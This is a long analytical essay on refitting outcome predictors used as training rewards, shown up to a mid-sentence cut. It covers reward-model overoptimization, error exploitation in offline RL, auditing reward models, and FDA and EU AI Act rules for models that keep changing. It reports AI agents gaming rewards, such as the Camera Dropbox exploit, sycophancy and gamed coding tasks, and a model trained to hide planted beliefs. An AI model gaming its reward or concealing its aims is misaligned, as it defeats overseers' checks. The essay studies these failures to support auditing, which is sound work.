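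They expect the overseer's forecast to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one and carrying it out. Grounded approval is a form of the approach that uses the results of an overseer finishing the task, except that the frozen decision-maker takes the overseer's place.

The list does not include outcome predictors. A frozen predictor is most similar to grounded approval, except that it uses old results instead of new ones. Each refit moves a predictor closer to the last row, as long as its estimates are accurate and the records include the relevant actions.

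The order is a conjecture based on incentives. The loan experiment compares approval from a language model's rating with approval from a frozen decision-maker's results. The researchers left a fuller test to others.

### A small test of learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began such a test by replacing the calculated approval with a learned one. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. He sampled moves from recorded episodes and fitted two simple classifiers to them. One estimated the chance that the episode would end as intended, and the other the chance that it would end in the exploit. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

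| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

Heath took the figures for ordinary RL and ideal approval from results that the original researchers had released, so they are not an independent replication. Only the learned-approval result is new, and its last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

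These results do not establish that learned approval prevented the exploit. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit anything. The agent's average score was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 it would get by using all 50 moves without success. Longer training might have led to the intended behaviour or to the exploit.

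Unlike a predictor of retention, the classifiers were fitted using someone's definition of which episodes counted as exploits, and the approval then subtracted points for actions likely to lead to exploits. Retention records show only who stayed, so a manipulative action that keeps people subscribed counts as a success. The result would therefore be weak evidence about ordinary outcome predictors even if the agent had learned the task. Relying on a definition of exploits also departs from MONA's original aim, which was to avoid exploits that the overseer can't recognize.

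Heath did not test approval based on an overseer's results or on simulated results, the cases where the loan experiment gives most reason to expect trouble. He ran his learned-approval tests with horizons of one and four moves, so they also provide little evidence about how learning errors and planning combine over longer horizons.

### The missing comparison

Neither study repeatedly refitted an outcome predictor while keeping everything else the same, so neither isolates the effect of the number of refits. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, the errors in the approval and the source of that approval, while Heath varied how the approval was learned and how long the agent trained.

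In theory, 49 refits would be enough for the agent in Camera Dropbox to reach the highest possible score, because an episode has at most 50 moves, and far fewer might be enough. The agent would then use the exploit wherever that raises its score. This assumes that the predictor learns from the score the agent actually receives, that its estimates are exact, and that the records cover every position and move, including those with a blocked camera. With real records, the agent might never reach that score if no agent in the first rounds happens to block the camera.

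## What goes wrong when the predictor is never refit?

A frozen predictor can become wrong in two ways. The world can change, so that the same action in the same state no longer leads to the same outcome. This problem affects any predictor that is not refit. The policy can also change as developers train it on the predictions, bringing about situations that were rare or absent in the predictor's training data. This second problem tends to get worse the longer they train.

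### A changing world and a changing policy

At stage 2 of the three-stage example, f₀ scores a nudge at 19 and serving at 10. Suppose a rival launches a similar service, and the habit the nudge creates now adds 8 sessions instead of 20. The nudge is then worth 8 − 1 = 7, but f₀ still scores it at 19, so the policy keeps nudging and loses 3 sessions, compared with serving, for every user who reaches stage 2. Other changes do no harm. If the rival instead reduced everyone's future sessions by a fifth, f₀ would overstate every outcome, but the best action at each stage would stay the same.

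Errors of the second kind appear even if nothing but the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy rarely sent notifications. A user who opened the app five times in the first week probably liked it, and most such users were still active after 90 days. A new policy that sends notifications every day gets many people to open the app five times without liking it. The old record contains hardly anyone like them, so f₀ gives them the same high score as the users who liked the app. The new policy itself violates comparability, the assumption that the old relation between early measurements and the outcome still holds.

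A company can tell the two problems apart by keeping a few users on the old policy. If forecasts for those users get worse, the world has changed. If forecasts get worse only for users of the new policy, the new policy is the likely cause.

### Why maximizing a prediction finds its overestimates

When nobody acts on a predictor's scores, its overestimates and underestimates may roughly cancel out, but a policy that picks the highest score favours actions the predictor overestimates. Suppose each action a service could take is really worth 10 sessions, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 session. The highest score will average about 11.5 with 10 possible actions, 12.5 with 100 and 13.2 with 1,000, but the chosen action will still be worth 10 sessions. A chatbot has far more than 1,000 possible replies.

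This is harmless as long as the actions are equally good, but the actions with the largest errors are often ones that the reference policy had reason to avoid. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options whose real rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Choices are noisy, so the better option wins a comparison only 73% of the time, and option 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, the usual fitting method places option 3 infinitely far above option 1, because no other comparison involves option 3, and the policy picks an option whose real reward is 0.

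Their remedy gradually replaces the recorded choices with the model's own probabilities during training, so that rarely compared pairs have little influence. This makes the policy less likely to favor an option because of a lucky result, but the true value of option 3 remains unknown.

Language models exploit similar mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, much as Meta's predictor of hearts had learned to reward farewells. A reward model can also start out accurate and become misleading. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a reward model that learns to tell human demonstrations from a language model's replies. As the language model improves, some cues no longer separate the two, but a reward model fitted only to the first replies can keep rewarding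 those cues. The method therefore alternates between refitting the reward model and training the language model.

Unlike these overestimates, the errors that limit planning are underestimates. In the three-stage example, f₀ scores the first nudge too low, but it may also score an unfamiliar action too high because it has little data on that action. Freezing f₀ preserves both kinds of error, and training then reinforces the actions it scores too high.

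### The rise and fall of the real score

The early evidence on fixed reward models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy models to predict those labels, then optimized a language model against one frozen proxy at a time. The proxy's score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

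They optimized either with RL or with best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, these formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n is 0.75 at a distance of 1, reaches its peak of 1 at a distance of 2, and falls back to 0 at a distance of 4. Larger proxies had a lower β, and more training data led to higher gold scores. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

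Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error are involved. The first is independent noise added to the real score, so optimizing the proxy partly selects for noise. If both the real score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any predicted gain is real. The real score therefore keeps rising with the proxy score, and this kind of noise cannot make it fall. They mainly attribute the fall to the second kind, which occurs on replies unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then makes its answers too long.

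More recent work relates the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in real reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of real rewards among the possible replies, K is the allowed divergence from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea behind the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant reply among those 2M. Once K is well above log(pM), additional optimization has nothing left to learn from the data and may start to exploit errors.

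In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest real score closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Additional comparisons therefore help less and less, since going from 600 to 300,000 makes the square root of log M only 40% larger.

Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the model that stood in for the real reward. A company that must wait 90 days for the real outcome can't do this during training. It sees only the predicted score, which may keep rising after the real outcome has started to fall.

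### Four rounds of refitting in AlpacaFarm

Gao and colleagues also used their RL formula to estimate what refitting would add. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score is higher than with a single round by

β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds, neither of which they tested. Under these assumptions, refitting reduces the damage from unfamiliar replies but not the loss from ordinary noise, because each new proxy has its own noise.

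*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices between replies and then trains a language model on that reward. The researchers compared three design choices using AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates such feedback. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a fixed gold model with 7 billion parameters chose between pairs of answers. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy on it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

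| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | The latest round, a sample from every round, or everything so far | Using everything was best |
| Reward for the policy | The latest model, the average or lowest score of all models, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small models, but combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend | Starting from the original policy was the most robust |

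In the first round, the real score collapsed once divergence from the original policy exceeded about 200, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original kept a positive real score even at high divergence, whichever data their reward model used. The gap between predicted and real scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

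More data explains only part of the improvement. A policy restarted from the original still avoided the collapse when its reward model was fitted to the latest round alone, although that reward model had no more data than the first one and the policy trained for no longer than before. Newer data from the relevant kinds of replies must therefore have helped. Keeping the older data as well helped further, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200.

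Restarting also prevents one round's damage from carrying over to the next. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average real scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Runs with blended starting points improved steadily, but those that had gone most badly wrong did not recover. The drawback of restarting is that each round has to repeat the optimization from the original policy.

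Restarting doesn't necessarily shorten a policy's plans, because a refit predictor's scores can preserve the plan from one round to the next. In the three-stage example, the second refit scores the three nudges at 17, 18 and 19. A policy trained on those scores learns the whole plan even if it starts as a copy of the reference policy.

AlpacaFarm can show the benefit of refitting but not the risk of steering. The gold model never changes, so it ranks any two answers the same way in round four as in round one. Real users might become dependent, bored or suspicious after weeks with a policy, and a later predictor would be fit to data from those changed users. The benchmark also scores each answer separately, so it includes no later decisions that could improve and change what a refit predicts. Wolf and colleagues point out that their procedure is a form of performative prediction, since each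 reward model affects which answers the next one is trained on. They add that small changes in the reward can cause large changes in the policy, so the convergence guarantee for retraining generally doesn't apply.

Training can also become unstable when the predictor is refit. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that a method that keeps updating its reward model outperformed training on a fixed set of feedback, but that the performance of earlier methods of this kind dropped sharply after some number of batches.

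### Re-estimating values from the same old logs

Developers can also try to update a predictor without any new outcomes. They train a policy on f₀, use the old logs to estimate Q under that new policy, and then improve the policy again. For each recorded step, the estimate moves towards

reward now + γ × current estimate for the action that the new policy would take in the next state

SARSA uses the action that the old policy took. Replacing that action with the new policy's choice lets developers calculate the new policy's value before deploying it, but this relies on estimates for actions that may be rare in the logs.

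A variation on the three-stage example shows how this can go wrong. As before, all users start at stage 0 and the reference policy nudges at random 1% of the time, so a log of a million users contains about one who received three nudges in a row. Suppose a nudge at stage 2 is worth only 4 sessions on average, because it annoys most people, but this one user happened to come back 19 times.

After one improvement step, the policy nudges at stage 2, which does little harm because almost nobody gets there. But when the developers re-estimate values from the same log, stage 2 appears to be worth 19 sessions, so a nudge at stage 1 scores 18. After another re-estimate, a nudge at stage 0 scores 17. Because of one lucky user, the policy now gives every user three nudges and gets 4 − 2 = 2 sessions per user instead of 10.

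Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. If the errors depend only on the data, the estimate for any policy π is

estimated Q_π(s, a) = true Q_π(s, a) + expected discounted sum of the errors that π will meet

The predictor's errors act as an additional reward. Each improvement step moves the policy towards overestimates, which tend to be largest where there is little data, and the next re-estimate spreads them to earlier states.

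The comparison of one improvement step with repeated steps used D4RL, a public collection of fixed data sets, many from simulated robots. The hopper and cheetah results given earlier showed clear differences, but the other direct comparisons were more mixed. In this table, a score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Robot and data | One step | Repeated, with full re-estimation | Repeated, with small updates |
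|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, middling | 86 | 76 | 75 |
| Walker, middling and expert | 111 | 76 | 108 |
| Hopper, middling and expert | 102 | 101 | 83 |
| Cheetah, middling and expert | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Walker, random | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Hopper, random | 8 | 15 | 10 |

The second 76 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 16. The researchers also compared the same one-step method with the best published results from several repeated methods. The one-step method did better on six of the nine robot data sets that contained some competent behaviour, and worse on all three random ones. On the random cheetah data, it scored 7, compared with 35 for the best repeated method.

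For all of these methods, the researchers could choose settings by testing policies in the simulator, an advantage most companies lack. This matters most for repeated steps, because scores often rose during training and then crashed unless the researchers kept the policy close to the old data. When they kept it close enough, the three methods performed about equally.

To check the explanation, the researchers fitted separate value estimates to independent data from the same old policy. Only the estimates used in training were systematically too high, so reusing the same data had caused the bias. However, the independent estimates also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the old one, so more data from the old policy would not have solved the coverage problem.

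Repetition can help when the data cover the relevant actions well, because re-estimation spreads correct information as well as errors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a gridworld that has one good square and many bad ones with noisy rewards. In the first version, a single step often did better than repeated steps. In the second, repeated steps did far better than one when the old policy was changed to visit the noisy squares more often and its own values were less useful for finding the good square.

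### Repeated steps with the same predictor

Choi and colleagues returned to the question in September 2026, but their repeated stages change only the reference policy that each new policy has to stay close to. In their theory, the same predictor scores every stage, with no new outcomes and no estimate of Q under the latest policy.

Errors therefore don't build up in the same way. The researchers prove that if the predicted value of every policy in the chain is within ε of the truth, errors in the predictor reduce the guaranteed gain by at most 2ε, however many stages there are. But ε may be large if the chain includes policies far from the data.

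One test of the idea used nine D4RL data sets and a common method that trains a policy and a predictor together. The average scores depended on how strongly training pushed the policy towards high predictions.

| Strength of the push | One stage | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 67 | 69 |
| Medium | 42 | 80 |
| Strong | 19 | 41 |

The gain in the middle row is large, but the researchers chose the boundaries between the rows after seeing the results. When they chose the best strength on two robots and tested it on a third, the averages were 75 with one stage and 78 with four, though the four-stage method did worse on the cheetah. Its main advantage seems to be that it tolerates a badly chosen strength.

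The results also do not isolate the benefit of moving the reference policy. In a control experiment where the later stages all stayed close to the first policy in the chain, the average score was about the same, though the effect on individual tasks ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 33. The predictor also kept learning during these runs, using actions from the first policy. With four stages, that policy gets only a quarter of the push, so it stays closer to the data, which may make the predictor more reliable. The predictor is still not refit, because all the outcomes come from the old data.

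### Why fresh outcomes also extend the plan

New outcomes would have shown that the lucky user was not typical. Suppose the developers deploy the policy that nudges at stage 2, while still nudging at random 1% of the time elsewhere. Of the next million users, about 100 reach stage 2 after two random nudges, and the policy nudges all of them. They come back an average of about 4 times, so refitting the predictor lowers the score from 19 to about 4, and the policy goes back to serving. The mistake loses about 600 sessions among the million users.

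Suppose the single record was accurate and a nudge at stage 2 really is worth 19 sessions. Records from the same 100 users confirm this and also raise the score of a nudge at stage 1 to 18. One more refit then completes the plan as before.

To find out whether the score at stage 2 is right, the developers have to observe what happens when a policy acts on it. Those observations also show what earlier actions are worth under that policy. Refitting the predictor on the complete outcomes therefore gives the developers both the correction and the longer plan, while re-estimating values from the old log can give them only the longer plan.

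Developers could instead keep f₀ and stop training early. Meta in effect did this by giving its long-run prediction little weight in its auctions. Stopping early limits both overoptimization and planning, but it also gives up some improvement. The right stopping point also depends on real outcomes, and developers who choose it by comparing 90-day retention are again selecting policies by their long-term effects.

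## What can an audit of the predictor establish, and for how long?

Before developers train a policy on an outcome predictor, an auditor can check which actions it scores highly and how much data supports those scores. If the predictor is frozen, the findings about its scores stay true throughout training. If it is refit, they can become false even when the developers have changed neither the code nor the stated objective. In both cases, the audit covers only the reward, so the trained policy needs its own audit.

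### Five checks on a frozen predictor

In the three-stage example, f₀ consists of only six scores, for serving and nudging at each stage, so an auditor can read them all.

| What to check | How | Result for f₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | List them, then change one at a time and see whether the scores change | The user's stage and the action |
| Outcome and horizon | Read the definition of the outcome and the code that fits the predictor | All future sessions, as they occurred under the recorded policy |
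| Source of the data | Count the records of each action in each state, by policy version | A policy that served, except for rare random nudges |
| Paired cases | Score two cases that differ in one behaviour | Nudging instead of serving changes the score by −1 at stages 0 and 1 and by +9 at stage 2 |
| Highest scores | Search for the cases that score highest | A nudge at stage 2, with 19 |

The last two checks show, before any training, that the policy will learn to nudge at stage 2. If the developers think the habit this nudge creates is harmful, they can change the reward before the policy starts nudging everyone who reaches that stage.

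The check on the outcome has to include the fitting method, because a predictor fitted to assume the best action at every later point already contains the whole plan. A company could describe both that predictor and f₀ as estimates of "expected future sessions".

An auditor can judge how far to trust a score by counting the records behind it. If all users start at stage 0 and the reference policy nudges 1% of the time, the score of 19 is based on the records of about one user in a million. The auditor also needs to know which policies produced the log, because records from a more persistent policy can make the first nudge score higher than serving.

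### Paired cases

Most research on auditing reward models is about models of human preference, which score a chatbot's reply by how much people are likely to prefer it. The methods also apply to outcome predictors, with some differences.

*DynaCF* (2026) defines a paired test precisely. It starts with two replies to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and calculates the margin:

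m = score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply

It then rewrites the preferred reply to neutralize surface features such as formatting, length or tone, while keeping the content, and recalculates the margin. The test records how much the margin changes and whether the preference flips, meaning the rewritten reply scores below the rejected one. Suppose the preferred reply scores 6 and the rejected one 4, but the preferred reply scores only 3.5 without its headings and bold type. The margin falls by 2.5, from 2 to −0.5, and the preference flips, which shows that the original preference came from the formatting rather than the content.

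When no valid rewrite is available, *DynaCF* sets the sensitivity to zero. This may be convenient in training, but in an audit it would give an untested case the same result as one that passed, so an auditor should report the two separately.

A simpler version tests the effect of a single word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) had a language model write replies to 1,000 prompts with and without the word "AI". The paper's reward model gave replies with the word an average score of 5.84 and replies without it 5.23, and it scored the reply with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs.

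An average like this can hide the cases that matter. In the example, suppose again that 90% of users start at stage 0 and 5% at each of the other stages. Averaged over these users, nudging instead of serving changes f₀'s score by

0.9 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.05 × 9 = −0.5

An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that f₀ discourages nudging, even though the policy is about to learn to nudge at stage 2. The policy chooses separately in each state, so the auditor has to check each state.

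Paired tests also require someone to think of the behaviour to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates this step. It sampled 50 pairs of replies that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for each preference, and discarded those that failed counterfactual tests. Six candidate mechanisms remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. It then fine-tuned three reward models on data built from such mechanisms. All three improved on two benchmarks of bias and largely kept their general ability.

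The improvement suggests that the mechanisms were real, but six findings from 50 pairs don't show how many others the method missed. Changing one attribute at a time is also difficult in practice. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes an instruction for a language model to improve one named attribute of a reply and leave the rest alone. But a reply rewritten to be warmer may also come out longer, and then the auditor can't tell which change the reward model responded to.

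An audit can establish that a retention predictor rewards replies that end with a question, but not that its scores are accurate. Readers can recognize a higher quality score for padding as a mistake because they can see that the padding has not improved the reply, but they can't tell by reading whether ending each reply with a question makes users 2 percentage points more likely to be active after 90 days. Checking that requires data on outcomes. Whether the company should want the effect is a separate judgment, since a manipulative reply can receive a high score that is accurate.

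### Why a clean audit can mislead

Auditors can't check every score a predictor could give a chatbot's responses, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 fragments. They therefore test a sample, while training pushes the chatbot toward the highest-scoring responses, whether or not the sample included them.

If the original chatbot produces a certain exploit once in 10,000 replies, an audit of 1,000 random replies has a 90% chance of missing it. Training that generates a million replies will produce it about 100 times and reinforce it each time. The audit should therefore include a deliberate search for high scores, ideally with as much effort as training will use. Even then, the search may find a different exploit from the one the policy finds. A policy that moves far from the old data can also reach the overestimates that cause overoptimization.

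A predictor can also pass a paired test and still reward the behaviour in practice. In *Alignment Tampering*, four outside reward models passed the keyword test but gave higher average scores to biased replies when the researchers sampled many replies and kept the best. This may be because the biased replies in the sample also differed in other ways that earned higher scores.

Both genuine and exploitative replies can score high, so a high score alone doesn't identify an exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sorted replies with scores above 0.85 into these two groups.

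| Kind of exploit | Genuine | Exploitative | Exploitative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length bias | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Gaming coding tasks | 2 | 303 | 99% |

In this range the score did little to separate the two kinds of reply, but a direction in the reward model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes to produce a score) separated them clearly. An auditor with access to the network can therefore detect differences that the scores alone don't reveal. However, these were three familiar kinds of exploit, and the method may not work on an unfamiliar one.

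*SAFER* (2025) examines the internals of reward models in a more open-ended way. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can often interpret these features. The researchers identified the ones related to safety and tested them by using them to corrupt and to clean the reward model's training data. Such work is necessary because freezing a large neural network keeps its parameters the same but does not make them easier to understand.

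Even a complete understanding of the predictor would not be an audit of the policy, because what a policy learns also depends on how long it trains, which actions it happens to try and what other rewards it receives. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, exploitative replies became more common as training went on, reaching 26% of all replies for sycophancy, 40% for length bias and 42% for coding. Inspecting the reward model before training could not have revealed those percentages. And if a product team keeps the version with the best retention, that version may nudge at stage 0 even though f₀ scores the nudge below serving.

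### What a refit does to the findings

If the predictor is frozen, an audit's findings about the scores it gives as rewards stay correct, but the findings about its accuracy may not, because the world can change in ways that make its forecasts wrong.

A refit changes the scores. At stage 0, the score for a nudge rises from 9 to 17 after two refits, because the policy has learned to follow it with two more nudges. The inputs, the definition of the outcome and the fitting method have not changed, so the first two checks in the table still hold. The other three are out of date because the data now come from a different policy, the paired cases give different results, and a search for high scores finds nudges at every stage.

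| Predictor | Nudge minus serve, stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | −1 | −1 | +9 | −0.5 |
| f₁ | −1 | +8 | +9 | −0.05 |
| f₂ | +7 | +8 | +9 | +7.15 |

The last column averages the paired test over the same mix of users as before. This average is slightly negative after the first refit and strongly positive after the second, so anyone who followed only this number would have no reason for concern until the predictor already rewarded the whole plan. Following the average number of sessions would be no better, because that number hardly rises until the third policy.

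### Comparing versions

An auditor comparing predictor versions can get an earlier warning by looking for the largest score changes instead of the average change. The auditor scores a fixed set of cases with each version, then lists the cases whose scores changed most and those where a different action now scores highest. After the first refit, the largest change is for a nudge at stage 1, whose score rises from 9 to 18. If outcomes take 90 days, this warning comes 90 days before the developers can train the policy that nudges nearly everyone.

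The results of such a comparison depend on which cases it uses. If they all come from stage 0, where most users are, the comparison will show no change after the first refit. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a similar dependence in language models. Its method compares the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next words and picks out the words whose scores differ most. The paper tests this on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes with chocolate in them, and was then trained to hide these beliefs. The method found individual beliefs and their common theme, but different collections of text could reveal different beliefs. An auditor of an outcome predictor should therefore deliberately include rare states, especially those where a plan's later steps would take place.

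A comparison shows that a score has risen, but not why. Users may have come to like nudges, or a few unusual records may have raised the average. To find out, the auditor can look at what happened after each nudge. Suppose a million users start at stage 0 under π₂, which randomly picks the action it doesn't favor 1% of the time. About 10,000 get a nudge at stage 0, and about 100 of those are then served at stage 1. If these 100 users average 9 sessions after the nudge's cost is subtracted, as they would have under the reference policy, the rise to 17 comes from the later nudges.

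In a case this simple, the auditor can calculate the later scores of 18 and 17 from the random nudges in the first log, without waiting for the refits. Re-estimating values from old logs is a risky way to produce rewards, because errors build up, but a false alarm in an audit does much less harm than a policy trained on the same error. For a real product, the calculation would need good records of rare states, which the company may not have.

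Retraining can also make an audit out of date before it is finished. Meta retrained the predictor in its auction test every 12 hours, so a two-week audit would describe a predictor 28 versions old. At that pace, people can audit the retraining procedure and automate the comparison of versions, but they can't examine each predictor before the policy uses it.

### Planned changes to medical devices

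Regulators of medical devices already face the problem of approving a model that will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) dates the first final guidance for AI to 4 December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three things:

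- the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the updates in the plan without a new application for each one. Other changes may still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

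Suppose the FDA regulates an app that decides when to remind patients to take a drug, and the manufacturer trains it to raise the predicted chance that they are still taking the drug after 90 days. A plan might allow a refit every quarter if the new predictor is at least as accurate on recent patients as the old one. In the three-stage example, every refit would pass this test. After π₁ has been in use, f₀ still scores a nudge at stage 1 at 9 when the real value is 18, so f₁ is more accurate, and a round later f₂ is more accurate than f₁. The test would not block any step towards the long plan, because each new predictor is better at forecasting what the policy will achieve.

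The plan would also have to cover the policy to catch this. Its impact assessment could, for instance, set a maximum number of reminders per patient, or require a new review if the app starts choosing a different action for a large group of patients. The FDA's three headings allow such limits, but a manufacturer that thinks only the predictor changes might not think to propose them.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

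Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must design these systems to prevent "possibly biased outputs" from influencing later inputs, or keep that risk to a minimum. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text as amended in July 2026.

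A refit predictor creates a loop of this general kind, since the policy's actions shape the outcomes the next predictor learns from. But the rule concerns outputs that may be biased, and the scores in the example are accurate, so the text doesn't settle whether the rule applies. A company could argue that the rule doesn't cover a loop that makes its predictions more accurate. A regulator could reply that a policy that steers users for its own benefit is biased in a broader sense. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle".

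Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

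It isn't clear that a quarterly refit qualifies. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a predictor that retrains itself twice a day better than one that engineers refit by hand. Also, a company can determine the refitting procedure in advance but may not know that a nudge at stage 0 will go from 9 to 17.

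*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats routine retraining as a grey area. The analysis had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one of its cases, an employer regularly retrains a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications, which may change how well the system performs for different demographic groups. CERRE reads the exception for continued learning as covering only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a provider has an incentive to describe its future changes broadly.

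CERRE's hospital example resembles refitting more closely. One system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The update improves the estimates for elderly patients and probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, but the alarm system may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Similarly, a refit can comply with its plan and improve the predictor while changing how the policy trained on it behaves.

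The American and European systems differ most in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under Article 43, providers in most of the Act's listed high-risk areas, including education and employment, assess their own systems without an outside body. Medical devices instead follow the procedures in the EU's device rules. The combined requirements for devices that continue to learn are unclear, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*.

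These duties also won't apply for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the rules on feedback loops and pre-determined changes as they were but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The postponement doesn't expressly cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but it delays both the requirements checked in a conformity assessment and the duty to undergo one, so Article 43 should have little practical effect before those dates.

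A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A frozen system in the private sector could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. It is uncertain whether a refit that leaves the code unchanged counts as a significant design change, for much the same reasons as under Article 43.

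Most of the products in the experiments so far would probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk list covers eight areas, such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, and a podcast recommender or a general chatbot doesn't obviously belong to any of them. For such products, the company largely decides whether anyone audits a new predictor before the policy trains on it.

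## Can a predictor be refit without closing the loop?

Refitting a predictor on the current policy's outcomes both corrects the predictor's errors and lengthens the policy's plans. Developers can partly separate the two effects by choosing whose outcomes they use, how many times they refit, how far each new policy may move and which parts of the predictor they update. Few of these designs have been tested directly, so much of the case for and against them rests on theory and the three-stage example.

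### Keeping some users on the reference policy

Medicine has a similar problem with risk scores. QRISK3 predicts a patient's risk of blood clots partly from high blood pressure, and doctors may treat patients with high scores. Treatment prevents some of the clots, so a new score fitted to the same patients' records would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients, who still receive ordinary care, and fitting the next score only to that group.

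For an outcome predictor, the held-out users would get the reference policy until their outcomes are complete, while everyone else gets the current policy. In the three-stage example, nudges in the held-out group score 9, 9 and 19, because the reference policy makes all the later decisions. Ten refits give the same scores as one, and the policy continues to nudge only at stage 2. But if a rival service reduces the value of the habit from 20 sessions to 8, the score at stage 2 falls to 7 and the policy returns to serving. Refitting this way therefore tracks changes in the world without extending the plan.

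Meta's auction test may have worked this way without anyone intending it. Xu and colleagues describe the training data as coming from the existing policy. If all of it did, Meta retrained the predictor about 84 times in six weeks without starting a second improvement step.

The main cost falls on the held-out users. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for N people, of whom n are held out, as

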